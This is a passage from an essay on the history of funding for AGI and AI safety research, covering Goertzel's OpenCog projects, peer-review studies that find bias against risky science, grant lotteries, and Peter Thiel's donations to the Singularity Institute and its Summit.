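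Goertzel (2010), in *what would it take to move rapidly*, described how contract work had affected the research. He estimated that his colleagues had built about 40 percent of the AGI design since 2001. Apart from the core infrastructure, they had mostly built the parts that were useful for Novamente's paying projects, not the parts that would have made the best foundation for AGI. Because the design depended on its components working together, he did not expect 40 percent of it to provide 40 percent of the full system's abilities.

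People who wanted to build AGI could therefore get commercial money, but their customers were buying applications, and the research advanced mainly where it overlapped with those applications. The full design might not have worked even if someone had paid for all of it.

### OpenCog and the Singularity Institute

In 2008, Novamente released some of its code as the basis of OpenCog, an open-source project that outside researchers and programmers could join. The Singularity Institute became a founding sponsor and, according to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, paid for one full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt. Google paid 11 students to work on OpenCog and a related biology project that summer. In *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), a post on Google's blog, the project's organisers reported that the most successful students had worked on "summer sized chunks"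 that were useful in their own right.

The institute was now paying for open-source code meant to lead to AGI, despite its 2004 policy of proving risky projects safe before starting them. Emerson (2008), in *February 2008 Update*, told supporters that staff were analysing the risks, but that early versions would be so far from AGI that the deeper ethical problems would arise only later. OpenCog also gave the institute an answer to critics who wanted to see running code. Yudkowsky later complained that people who had refused to support an organisation that wrote no code were no keener once it was supporting OpenCog.

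The arrangement did not last long. Goertzel described its end in a 2010 essay republished by the IEET, an emerging-technology think tank. The relationship shrank when Michael Vassar replaced Emerson as head of the institute, which then decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel gave up his title of Director of Research because OpenCog was the only research he had directed there.

In the same essay, Goertzel rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably wipe out humanity. He doubted that such a proof was possible and thought researchers would learn more by experimenting with early systems. Some of the institute's sympathisers wanted him to fail. When he wrote about his lack of money that October, one anonymous reader was "actually quite glad", because the problem of Friendly AI was still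 unsolved. Some of the few people who took AGI seriously enough to consider funding it thought that funding Goertzel would be dangerous.

### The $25 million that nobody gave

In the October 2010 essay, Goertzel estimated the cost of doing the work properly. He wanted 33 people, most of them experienced programmers, at an average cost of $130,000 a year each. That came to $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover computers and an office. The five-year total was $25 million, or as little as $10 million if the team worked in a cheaper country and hired more local staff. He expected the result to be an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character with roughly the general abilities of a small child.

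Goertzel had spoken to several people who could afford to fund his work, and he believed that many would if they were confident of success, but they had no good way to judge its chances. An AI expert at the local university would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. Goertzel's own case took up a 900-page book, which he did not expect a donor to read, and he admitted that even it did not prove the design would work. He decided he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration as startling as the first satellite, but he could not see how to produce one without serious funding. The Singularity Institute had faced the same problem in 2001.

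Webmind's history gave a cautious donor another reason to hesitate. The company had raised $21 million, nearly as much as Goertzel was now asking for, and had ended with a program that ran too slowly to be taught. Much of that money had gone to products and sales, and his team had learned from its mistakes, so a second attempt might have gone better. But his estimates of progress gave a donor little to rely on. In 2001 he thought his system was three-quarters finished, and in 2010 he estimated that its successor was 40 percent finished.

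Founders with their own money did not have to convince others that a theory deserved years of work. Jeff Hawkins, who had grown rich from the Palm handheld computer, turned to brain research and in 2005 co-founded Numenta, a company that tried to build intelligent software based on a theory of how the cortex works. Goertzel had no such fortune, and in 2001, after Webmind closed, he was struggling to pay the rent.

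### Hong Kong grants and crypto tokens

OpenCog's steadiest support came from the Hong Kong government. Between 2010 and 2016, its Innovation and Technology Fund made three grants for joint projects between Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Goertzel's companies. Each grant paid for six or seven programmers. The programmers used OpenCog to control characters in video games, then toy robots, and finally virtual agents that helped people choose what to watch or read.

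Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Fund required a contribution from industry. *Funder humanoid robots Hong Kong Innovation And Technology Fund*, an entry in LittleSis, a public database of funding relationships, reports that the government paid 90 percent of the robot project and Novamente 10 percent, while the robot maker Hanson supplied two robots. Each private dollar therefore brought in nine public dollars, which made small donations unusually valuable. Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026) puts the public money at HK$8.9 million or more, about $1.14 million, some of it matched with gifts from Jeffrey Epstein, who had also paid for a research fellowship for Goertzel in 2001.

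These grants suited AGI research better than Novamente's contracts had, because the programmers were working on OpenCog itself. But each proposal had to promise a particular use for OpenCog, and each grant ran for a fixed term, so Goertzel had to find the next product and the next 10 percent every couple of years.

The Hong Kong government also lent about $600,000 to Aidyia, a hedge fund where Goertzel was chief scientist, for research on predicting the local stock market. This was a new attempt at Webmind's first product. Aidyia had to match the money but had to repay the loan only if the research led directly to profits above a set amount, so the government took a risk that a bank would normally refuse.

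In 2017 Goertzel founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace where developers can offer AI services without a central company in control. It raised money that year by selling its own crypto tokens. Buyers of such tokens can spend them on the platform or resell them, but do not normally get a share of the company or a say in its research. Selling tokens lets a project raise money from a large number of strangers without having to persuade a committee or an expert reviewer.

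A token sale also eases the problem of a distant payoff. Buyers can make a profit within weeks if the price rises, whether or not anyone ever builds an AGI. But they can lose interest just as quickly, and an organisation that keeps its savings in its own tokens loses money when the price falls. The organisation also has to build and maintain a marketplace to give the tokens a use.

SingularityNET and Hanson Robotics became major financial supporters of OpenCog, according to a LittleSis profile. SingularityNET later announced more than $1 million in grants for outside AGI developers whose projects were meant to complement its own research, according to an announcement carried by RoboticsTomorrow.

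## Why science agencies mark down risky proposals

NIST rejected Goertzel's 2005 application even though reviewers gave it nearly full marks. Goertzel blamed political connections. Economists who have studied other grant decisions point instead to a tendency among reviewers and panels to prefer safe research to bold research, even at agencies that ask for bold research. Most of their evidence comes from medicine and university science, where agencies rely on peer review. Researchers score each proposal, and officials usually fund the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out.

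Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, use "risk" to mean uncertainty about how a project will turn out, from no result to an exceptional one. Most failed research harms nobody and loses only the time and money spent on it. They also distinguish projects whose odds experts can estimate from cases of "ambiguity", where experts cannot estimate the odds and may not even be able to list the possible outcomes. A seed AI was a case of ambiguity, while the studies below mostly concern projects that were much easier to judge.

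### An experiment at Harvard Medical School

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, turned a real grant competition at Harvard Medical School into an experiment. The school asked for ideas about endocrine (hormone) disease and received 150 proposals of about six pages. The best 12 would each win $2,500 and form the basis of a second round worth $1 million.

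The school recruited 142 of its faculty as reviewers. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or what anyone else thought of it, so neither an applicant's reputation nor a persuasive colleague could affect the scores.

Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel ones of similar quality, when the average score was 5.7. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and a proposal counted as more novel if more of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in a published paper. The estimate uses 689 scores for proposals from inside the university, because only those applicants had records detailed enough for the comparison.

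The most novel fifth of the proposals accounted for most of the penalty. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised the score, so reviewers seemed to distrust large departures from familiar work rather than novelty itself.

Reviewers were also harder on work close to their own. Those who had published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points lower than those who had not. When closeness was measured more finely, by comparing the keywords in each proposal with those in the reviewer's papers, the closest reviewers gave scores about one point lower than the most distant. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so closeness itself must have caused the difference.

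Boudreau and colleagues found little sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests. The team thought that specialists noticed more faults, and that reviewers of every kind misread very novel ideas by fitting them into what they already knew. Although the specialists were harsher, their rankings seemed more meaningful than the averages of larger, less expert groups, particularly among the best proposals.

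Goertzel had expected an AI expert at a donor's local university to dismiss his plans. The Harvard result suggests that such an expert would be a tougher judge than a scientist from another field. It is weaker evidence about which of them would be right. The experimenters assigned reviewers at random but could not randomize how novel the proposals were, so they could not rule out that very novel proposals were less promising on average.

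### Renewals at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, spent $32 billion on outside projects in 2021. Its standard grant for a scientist who runs a laboratory is the R01. Outside researchers normally cannot see rejected applications, so Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied whether the NIH renewed R01s when they ended. It renewed 45.2 percent of the 103,164 grant periods they studied between 1980 and 2015.

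They judged how risky the work had been from the papers it produced. No single measure captures risk well, so they used four.

| Sign of risk | What it measures | Renewal gap between the safest and riskiest tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | The distance in citation rank between a grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the work but ignore the older research behind it | 11.1 points |
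| Pivoting | How far the work departs from the scientist's own earlier research | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | How far the work departs from what other funded scientists in the field are doing | 4.0 points |

Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the NIH renewed risky grants less often than safe ones on every measure of risk they used. The gaps remained after they allowed for differences in the scientists' age, past citations, earlier funding and institution.

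Part of each gap came from a higher renewal rate for unusually safe work. On the disruption measure, the safest tenth had a renewal rate 8.9 percentage points above the middle of the range, while the riskiest tenth was 2.2 points below it. The published figures imply that the riskiest tenth won renewal about 41 to 43 percent of the time on each measure. A penalty of that size could push a field towards safer work over many years, but it would not completely exclude scientists who take risks.

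The penalty for risk tended to be larger for scientists on their first R01 grant and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, although there were too few academy members for a precise estimate. Reviewers may have trusted eminent scientists more than newcomers to succeed with risky work.

These findings are correlations. A grant that produced one celebrated paper and several ignored ones looks risky, but a committee could also reasonably find it disappointing. Some scientists may not have applied for renewal. But the study covers only grants that had already passed one review, so the boldest ideas may have been rejected before they could enter the data. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore think their figures probably understate the penalty.

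### Howard Hughes and the European Research Council

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, supports scientists for seven years and places less weight on preliminary results than the NIH does. In a 2011 comparison summarised by Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Howard Hughes investigators used more novel keywords and produced more hits, but also more flops, than similar scientists on NIH grants.

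The difference may have come from the institute picking bolder people, or from its long grants letting ordinary scientists take more chances. Either way, an established institution paid for more failures as well as more successes, so large funders need not be cautious.

The European Research Council tried something similar with public money. When the European Union set it up in 2007, its mission statement encouraged "high risk/high gain pioneering proposals". It offered large five-year grants, told its panels not to avoid risk and let them decide which proposals to fund. By 2013 it had received about 43,000 applications and funded about 4,400.

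Veugelers and colleagues examined a sample of 10,036 of these applications. They could not read the proposals, so they looked at the applicants' earlier papers. They counted a paper as highly novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together and if the combination was among the most unusual 1 percent in its field. Applicants who had written at least one such paper in the previous five years were less likely to win a grant than those who had not. This was true even among applicants who had also written some of the most cited papers in their fields.

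The penalty was largest for early-career applicants. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, add that young applicants from leading institutions escaped it. This fits the NIH results. Reviewers seem more willing to accept an unusual idea when something else about the applicant reassures them.

The council's procedure may have worked against its mission. In the first stage, each panel read 100 to 200 applications, each with only a short proposal and a CV. Panel members short of time could look up an applicant's citation counts, which undervalue novel work because other scientists take years to adopt it. A highly novel paper is less likely than a conventional one to be among the most cited 1 percent during the first three years after publication, but nearly twice as likely after fifteen years.

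Other funders show a similar pattern. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019), in *Does it pay to do novel science?*, studied every application to a leading Swiss programme meant to encourage breakthroughs. They found that scientists with a record of novel work applied more often, received lower ratings and won fewer grants. The European Research Council's current mission statement emphasises excellence and no longer stresses high risk.

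### How caution builds up

*Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) traces a proposal from the scientist to the agency's budget and suggests where caution might enter at each step. Most of its explanations are hypotheses, though later studies have supported some.

Scientists who expect an agency to reject a bold idea may propose a safe one instead. In the European study, young applicants rejected at the final stage later produced less novel work than those who won. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a quick-decision programme. Of those surveyed, 78 percent said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them.

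Many American medical scientists also have to raise their own salaries from grants, so they can lose their jobs if a risky project fails. At the University of Pennsylvania, for example, Katalin Karikó wanted to treat disease with messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins. She submitted more than 20 grant applications and repeatedly failed to get the money. The university took her off the faculty track, and in 1995 she accepted a lower post with no prospect of promotion.

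Karikó later worked with the immunologist Drew Weissman, who paid for some of their early work from an NIH grant on a different subject. In 2005 they published a way to stop the immune system from attacking synthetic messenger RNA, and two of the main Covid-19 vaccines relied on this technology. Even after the discovery, reviewers of a 2007 application complained of "insufficient preliminary data".

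The story is famous because Karikó was right. It does not show how many other applications that reviewers rejected for similar reasons deserved to fail. The early reviewers also had grounds for doubt, since nobody yet knew how to get mRNA past the immune system.

Applicants who are sure of rejection may never apply, so a lack of recorded refusals can hide the effect of agencies' caution. The Singularity Institute's early record, which contains no refusals, may be an example.

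#### What a single score leaves out

Reviewers often have to combine a project's value and its chance of success into one number. Suppose one project has a 2 percent chance of producing a result worth 100 units, and another is certain to produce a result worth 2 units. Both have an expected value of 2, so a reviewer might give them the same low score. An agency looking for breakthroughs could not tell from the scores which project might produce one.

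Franzoni and Veugelers report that reviewers' scores for a proposal's methods carry roughly twice as much weight as their scores for its potential impact. This favours projects with enough preliminary work to look feasible. A scientist may therefore need a grant to get the results required to win one. The Singularity Institute faced the same problem when critics asked for running code.

#### How averaging rejects a favourite

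Agencies then have to combine several opinions. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 10 and the agency can fund only one.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Reviewer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold proposal | 10 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Safe proposal | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Two reviewers think the bold proposal is as good as a proposal can be. Nobody is excited about the safe one, but it wins because nobody dislikes it. If the agency dropped the two lowest scores for each proposal, the bold one would win by 8 to 7 with the same reviews.

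Averaging is still reasonable in many cases. Three of the five reviewers thought the bold proposal was poor, and they may have seen a flaw that the enthusiasts missed. The argument for another rule depends on whether strong disagreement is sometimes a sign of unusual promise.

Panel discussions can further reduce a risky proposal's chances. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite evidence that reviewers lower their scores after hearing criticism more than they raise them after hearing praise. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study of ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same scores. The foundation funded 21.4 percent of applications overall, so this cut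 a novel proposal's chances by 7 to 9 percent.

Yudkowsky had guessed in 2002 that committee members were afraid of looking foolish to one another. The Danish result fits this guess, because the penalty appeared only when reviewers had to decide together. But the reviewers might instead have changed their minds because a colleague pointed out a real problem.

#### Agencies that have to show results

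A large agency should be able to tolerate more risk than a single scientist, because it can fund many projects. If it funded 100 unrelated projects that each had a 5 percent chance of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one breakthrough would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. But panels usually judge proposals one at a time, and because each of the 100 projects would probably fail, a panel could find a good reason to reject every one.

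Agencies also depend on politicians for next year's budget. Breakthroughs may take decades, while steady, modest results are easy to report. Officials can be cautious even without a review panel. From 1990 to 2006, programme directors at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) could give small grants to risky projects without outside review. The programme produced some important science, but the directors routinely used only a small percentage of the money available.

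### How far this applies to speculative AI

Harvard's reviewers marked down very novel proposals, but Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the NIH renewed novel grants more often and risky ones less often, by about the same amount. The two findings on novelty may differ partly because the NIH panels were judging work that had already produced papers, while the Harvard reviewers had only ideas to read.

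A proposal can also be new without being very risky. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, they contradicted decades of medical belief, but they could test the idea by looking for the bacteria in patients, and Marshall could swallow some himself. Nobody could test a seed AI as easily. The idea was new and the work was hard, and if an early version had failed to improve itself, that would not have shown whether a better version could.

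Caution may also be the right policy. Researchers are often too optimistic about their own projects, and Franzoni and Veugelers acknowledge that many risky or novel proposals have no potential for a breakthrough. Public officials have a duty to spend taxpayers' money carefully, and a funder that accepted every risky proposal would soon have no money left for the good ones.

Azoulay and Greenblatt nevertheless suspect that the NIH is too cautious. By two of their four measures, the penalty for risk was larger in newer areas of research, where reviewers know least and would learn the most from a test. Among the grants that the NIH renewed, later patents generally cited the riskier ones more often. If risky grants have to be better than safe ones to be renewed, the NIH is probably turning away some it should keep. However, patents are a narrow measure of value, and this evidence covers only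 renewed grants.

None of these studies covered attempts to build superhuman AI or make it safe. On average, the scientists in the NIH data had finished their training 18.7 years earlier and had published 56 papers. They worked in recognised fields and had laboratories. Their experience shows that reviewers are somewhat harder on bold work by qualified people, but not how the same reviewers would treat a proposal from outside the profession.

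Other disadvantages would have counted against the Singularity Institute at almost any agency. Yudkowsky had no degree and hardly any academic publications, and the institute had no university behind it. NIH reviewers score a project's importance, originality and methods, as well as the investigator and the institution. The institute would have done badly on the last two even if reviewers had admired its ideas. It also had no experimental results to support its methods.

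Goertzel, who did have academic credentials, eventually got his Hong Kong grants with a university partner, a company to share the cost and the promise of a practical product, all of which would have reassured a cautious official. Bias against risk probably made funding harder to get for both men, but the bias measured in ordinary science is too small to explain why speculative AI got almost nothing. The missing credentials and the lack of any agreed way to judge the work probably mattered more.

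### Lotteries and golden tickets

Agencies have tried to solve the problem by setting money aside for risky projects. In 2021, the NIH made 106 awards under its high-risk programmes, worth $329 million over five years. That is about $66 million a year, or roughly 0.2 percent of its spending on outside research. The European Research Council's experience suggests that such programmes also need different rules, because panels can keep choosing as they did before, even when an agency has asked them to be bold.

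One new rule is a partial lottery, in which reviewers first remove the proposals they consider unsound and the agency then draws some or all of the winners at random from the rest. This prevents a panel from using tiny differences in score, or an applicant's fame, to choose between proposals that are about equally good. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, note that people disagree about whether this is fairer than ordinary peer review, partly because they define fairness differently.

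The Austrian Science Fund has run one of the best-studied funding lotteries since 2019. Its 1000 Ideas programme offers grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years and tells applicants that failure is acceptable. The fund's scientific board screens anonymous proposals, an international jury decides which are good enough, and a partial lottery helps make the final choice.

Vingre, one of the evaluators, reports in *Funding high-risk research* that the choice of winners depended less on applicants' past citations, and more on signs of novelty and work across disciplines, than it did for the fund's ordinary grants. Citations to the resulting work also varied more, as expected if the projects were truly risky. About a quarter of the winners said their projects had not met the original aims, but most reported no trouble publishing what they had learned.

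These results are encouraging, but the lottery may not be the only cause. The programme also hides applicants' names, gives small grants and invites unusual ideas, any of which could have changed who applied and who won. The Austrian fund, FWF, has said that further improvements will depend on its budget for 2027 to 2029. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has also tried a partial lottery, and Mesa reported in *Q&A* that the trial would last three years.

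A "golden ticket" lets each reviewer choose one proposal in a funding round and have it funded even if everyone else objects. In the example above, either of the two admirers could have saved the bold proposal. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, explains that reviewers can use the ticket before they know their colleagues' opinions or after the panel has met. Reviewers who use it early may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway, while those who wait may lose the courage to defend one that everyone else dislikes.

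Two European foundations, Villum Fonden and the Volkswagen Foundation, use golden tickets in some of their programmes. The NSF has worked on its own version but had published no report on it by October 2025. Computer simulations suggest that tickets help novel proposals, but evidence from actual funding rounds will take years to gather because each round funds only a few proposals that would otherwise have been rejected.

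Some funders go further and let one person make most of the decisions. This makes them more like a rich individual than a committee, since only one person has to be convinced. In 2018 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical foundation, announced a £250 million Leap Fund whose chief executive would choose the projects and could move money between them. Open Philanthropy had already adopted a similar tolerance of failure, which it called hits-based giving.

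Agencies can also pay in stages, beginning with a small grant and adding more if the project meets its milestones. DARPA and venture capitalists often fund projects this way. It suits research that can start small and produce a clear early result, but seed AI researchers could not promise such a result.

Of these remedies, a golden ticket would have helped the early AI groups most, provided that at least one reviewer believed in them. A lottery would have helped only if a jury had first judged their proposals scientifically plausible, which it might not have done in 2000, when few scientists took the aim seriously.

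### Public money for AI safety

Private donors had supported AI safety research for more than two decades before government money reached it. In 2023, the NSF opened a $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy. The NSF asked for ways to make systems that learn from data behave safely, including in conditions their designers had not foreseen.

In 2023 the British government committed an initial £100 million to a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced AI systems with its own staff and also pays for outside research. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control and making sure they do what their designers intend. Other governments, companies and charities contributed to the fund.

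By then, most of the obstacles a science agency would have faced in 2000 had shrunk. Powerful AI systems existed, so researchers could run experiments on them and report results within a year or two. Universities employed people who could review the proposals, some of whom had entered the field through privately funded schemes such as the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition. Officials could also explain the spending to politicians as a response to products that millions of people were already using. They could see a reason to fund the work without accepting the Singularity Institute's argument about self-improving machines or backing a single untested design.

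## Peter Thiel, the Singularity Summit and matched donations, 2005-2012

Peter Thiel could fund research without the review panel a science agency would need. He had co-founded the payment company PayPal in 1998, made tens of millions of dollars when eBay bought it in 2002, and become the first outside investor in Facebook. He was the kind of donor the Singularity Institute had hoped for since 2000. The institute then spent several years looking for more donors like him and persuading people with much less money to give alongside them.

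### What Thiel gave

Thiel's first known support was a matched donation drive that ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. He offered to match up to $100,000, and other donors gave enough to claim the full amount. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he joined the institute's board of advisors six days before the drive ended. This role, unlike a directorship, gave him no power to stop the institute's work.

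In May 2007, the institute announced a matching drive with a limit of $400,000. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) named Thiel as its backer, but he had promised only half of the matching money. In its own announcement, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), the institute thanked several matching donors and said the money would help expand research, education and outreach.

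The 2007 drive fell short. Years later, one supporter recalled that it had not reached half its target by the deadline, while another thought it had raised about $270,000. *SIAI*, the independent analysis of the institute's tax returns, lists a $125,000 gift from Thiel that year, less than the $200,000 he had promised. This would make sense if he only matched what other people gave, since half of $270,000 is $135,000. Robert Zahra also gave $123,000 in 2007, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000.

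Staff told GiveWell (2011), the charity evaluator, that the institute had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. He therefore provided 36 to 50 percent of its income. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. The gifts described so far total only $475,000, so most of the money came in payments that are harder to date. MIRI now counts the foundation as a past contributor, meaning it has given less than $500 in the past five years. The next largest donor in that group gave $367,574.

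These were large sums for the institute but not for Thiel. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006) reported his pledge to the Methuselah Foundation, which supported Aubrey de Grey's attempts to postpone ageing. That pledge was more than twice what the institute ever received from him. He also gave $500,000 in 2008 and $250,000 in 2010 to the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to build self-governing communities at sea, and his gifts to it had reached $1.25 million by 2011. His fellowship offered $100,000 each to 20 people under 20 who wanted to pursue their own projects instead of going to college, a total of $2 million for a single year's group.

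### Why he gave

In a statement used in the institute's appeal *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), Thiel said he wanted a forum for serious research on how to make AI "friendly to humans rather than hostile". He praised the staff for doing so much "on a shoestring budget" and, in an investor's terms, called the gifts "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy", because a small amount of money could make a big difference. Thiel was attracted partly by the institute's low budget, which Yudkowsky had argued against in 2000.

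He also wanted his gifts to influence what other people thought. Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014) says he "crafts his gifts to make a point". Foundations rarely give money to businesses, but his foundation's Breakout Labs programme gave charitable money to 19 young companies in two years, including $350,000 to one that grew leather from animal cells. In a San Francisco Chronicle interview quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser*, Thiel blamed some of America's pessimism on a sense that life would not get dramatically better. He hoped that ambitious research would change this.

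A donor with that aim does not need to know the odds that a seed AI will work. If the institute's conferences and articles made people take the far future more seriously, Thiel's donations would have achieved something even if nobody ever built a seed AI. Most science agencies could not count this as a success, because they had to judge whether the research itself was likely to produce results.

### The Singularity Summit

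Yudkowsky had expected rich supporters to read something and then get in touch. From 2006, the institute could also meet them at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it started with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author known for forecasting the Singularity. The first Summit, a free one-day event, took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The speakers included Thiel, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, a critic of the kind of future many of the others wanted.

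Later Summits usually lasted two days and attracted more speakers from established institutions. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, spoke in 2007, and Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, spoke in 2008. Such speakers were useful to the institute, whose founder had no degree, because donors could see that respected scientists were willing to discuss the subject, even if they did not endorse the institute's views.

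The institute had once waited for strangers to respond to its web pages, but the social events brought it closer to people with money. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes a party for perhaps 100 guests from the technology world, held at Thiel's San Francisco house to open the 2007 Summit.

The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, about four-fifths of what Thiel is listed as giving that year. In 2008 the institute began to charge for tickets and accept sponsors. It ran a deficit that year, its only one between 2002 and 2009. *SIAI* suggests that the deficit came from spending the 2007 surplus. The Summit's costs kept rising, but income from tickets and sponsors rose too, and in 2010 the event made a surplus for the first time. Staff told GiveWell that it was slightly profitable. One supporter reported that a ticket for the 2011 Summit cost $385 if bought by the end of July.

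Attendance figures are less certain because they are estimates from the institute's tax returns. The 2009 Summit, the first in New York, was larger than the previous year's in San Jose, and the 2010 Summit was reportedly the largest up to then. The institute also put recordings online, which drew hundreds of thousands of viewers, according to *SIAI*.

Nobody can say how much the Summit raised in donations. Donations began to grow strongly in 2006, but Thiel's first match and the first Summit both happened that year, and the tax returns do not show where donors first heard of the institute. *SIAI* predicted that most of the benefits would come later, through the people who met there. Luke Nosek, another co-founder of PayPal, told a smaller Summit in Salt Lake City that he and his former colleagues had spent their twenties trying to turn money into more money, until something like a spiritual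 conversion in 2008 changed his priorities. He later helped back one of the institute's matched drives.

The Summit's audience could also be useful to people raising money for other projects. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Summit in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Thiel's venture firm became one of DeepMind's early investors.

Singularity University, a separate organisation that taught courses on new technology, acquired the Summit from the institute in December 2012. Some supporters were pleased that the institute could concentrate on research. By then it had other ways to find donors. Yudkowsky had set up LessWrong, a website about clear thinking, in 2009, and in 2010 he began publishing a long Harry Potter story whose hero thinks like a scientist. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, at least four of the institute's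 major donors in 2013 had first come across the institute through the story.

### Eight pitches in one evening

In December 2010, Thiel tried to interest other rich people in the causes he supported. He invited about 200 of them to an auditorium at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts, where eight organisations each had about five minutes to present their work. The Singularity Institute presented, as did the Seasteading Institute, the SENS Foundation, which worked on reversing ageing, and the X Prize Foundation, which offered prizes for inventions. The Foresight Institute, whose early funding Yudkowsky had asked about in 1999, also presented. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reported on the evening.

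Thiel's foundation promised to match guests' donations made before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. If all 200 guests had given the full amount to all eight organisations, it would have owed $1.6 million. Each organisation could have received at most $400,000 through the match, half from the guests and half from the foundation. The $1,000 limit meant Thiel was asking guests for sums they would hardly notice, and they could give to all eight without deciding which ideas were good.

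In his speech, Thiel defended the choice of groups by distinguishing two kinds of technological progress. "Extensive" progress means copying something that already works, while "intensive" progress means making the best existing things dramatically better. He admitted that outsiders might find all eight groups "really weird and really strange", but argued that anything truly new would look that way.

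Thiel was right that new ideas often look strange, but most bad ideas do too, and his argument gave the guests no way to tell good ideas from bad ones. It worked better as a reply to people who dismissed a project only because it sounded odd. Thiel was asking his guests to avoid penalizing novelty the way the Harvard reviewers had. He offered them his own reputation for spotting good investments early in place of a review.

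He thought people who had made their money in technology would be especially receptive, since it made sense for them to put some of it back into technological charities. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, told the Chronicle that donors like Thiel could give up the emotional satisfaction of quick results for the chance of "a really huge win". Such donors were rare even in Silicon Valley, which may be why Thiel gathered so many potential donors in one room.

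### What the money paid for

By early 2011 the institute was spending about $500,000 a year. It paid Yudkowsky about $80,000, more than three times the stipend he had received in 2002. Michael Vassar, the president, earned $60,000, the chief operating officer about $50,000, and Anna Salamon, a researcher, $36,000. A programme for visiting fellows, most of whom got only room and board, cost about $15,000 a month. The four salaries and the fellows programme made up most of the institute's spending, at roughly $406,000 a year.

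The institute had increased its activities without going into debt, but its savings would not have covered a year's costs. If Thiel had stopped giving in 2010, it would have had to replace $250,000 or cut its budget by up to half. *SIAI* expresses surprise at how much the institute relied on a few large donors, rather than the many small ones expected.

The institute had also lost money to theft. In November 2009, Amy Willey, an intern, noticed irregularities in the accounts, and the institute reported that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than Thiel had given in his first match. The institute pressed criminal charges, promoted Willey, and arranged for board members to watch its bank accounts online. It later recovered some of the money.

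The board also changed around this time. According to a supporter who discussed the theft online, the five directors were now Vassar, Yudkowsky and three recent major donors. The donors could therefore outvote the staff, an arrangement Yudkowsky had feared in 2000. After the theft, the donors had good reason to watch the accounts.

### The matched drives

From 2010, the institute ran matched donation drives at least once a year. The first had a limit of $100,000 and ended on 28 February. On the last day, Khan (2010) reported in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, on Discover magazine's website, that the drive was still $11,840 short. The final gifts arrived in time. A tally in *The last days of the Singularity Challenge* (2010) shows that $78,455 of the $100,000 went to the unrestricted general fund.

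Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to create Skype, and Edwin Evans matched donations in the next drive, from December 2010 to January 2011. MIRI (2011) announced that donors had given the full $125,000, which the match brought to $250,000. The total would cover half a year's spending at the rate the staff described to GiveWell a few weeks later.

A drive in the summer of 2011 had the same $125,000 limit, but this time the institute listed 19 backers. They included Nosek, Evans, Zahra, Cartmell, a software company called Quixey, and someone who posted online as Clippy, a fictional paperclip-making AI. If they shared the cost equally, each promised about $6,600. Thiel was not among them, although the appeal used his statement. In six years, the institute had gone from one donor who could match $100,000 to a group of mostly ordinary professionals who could match $125,000.

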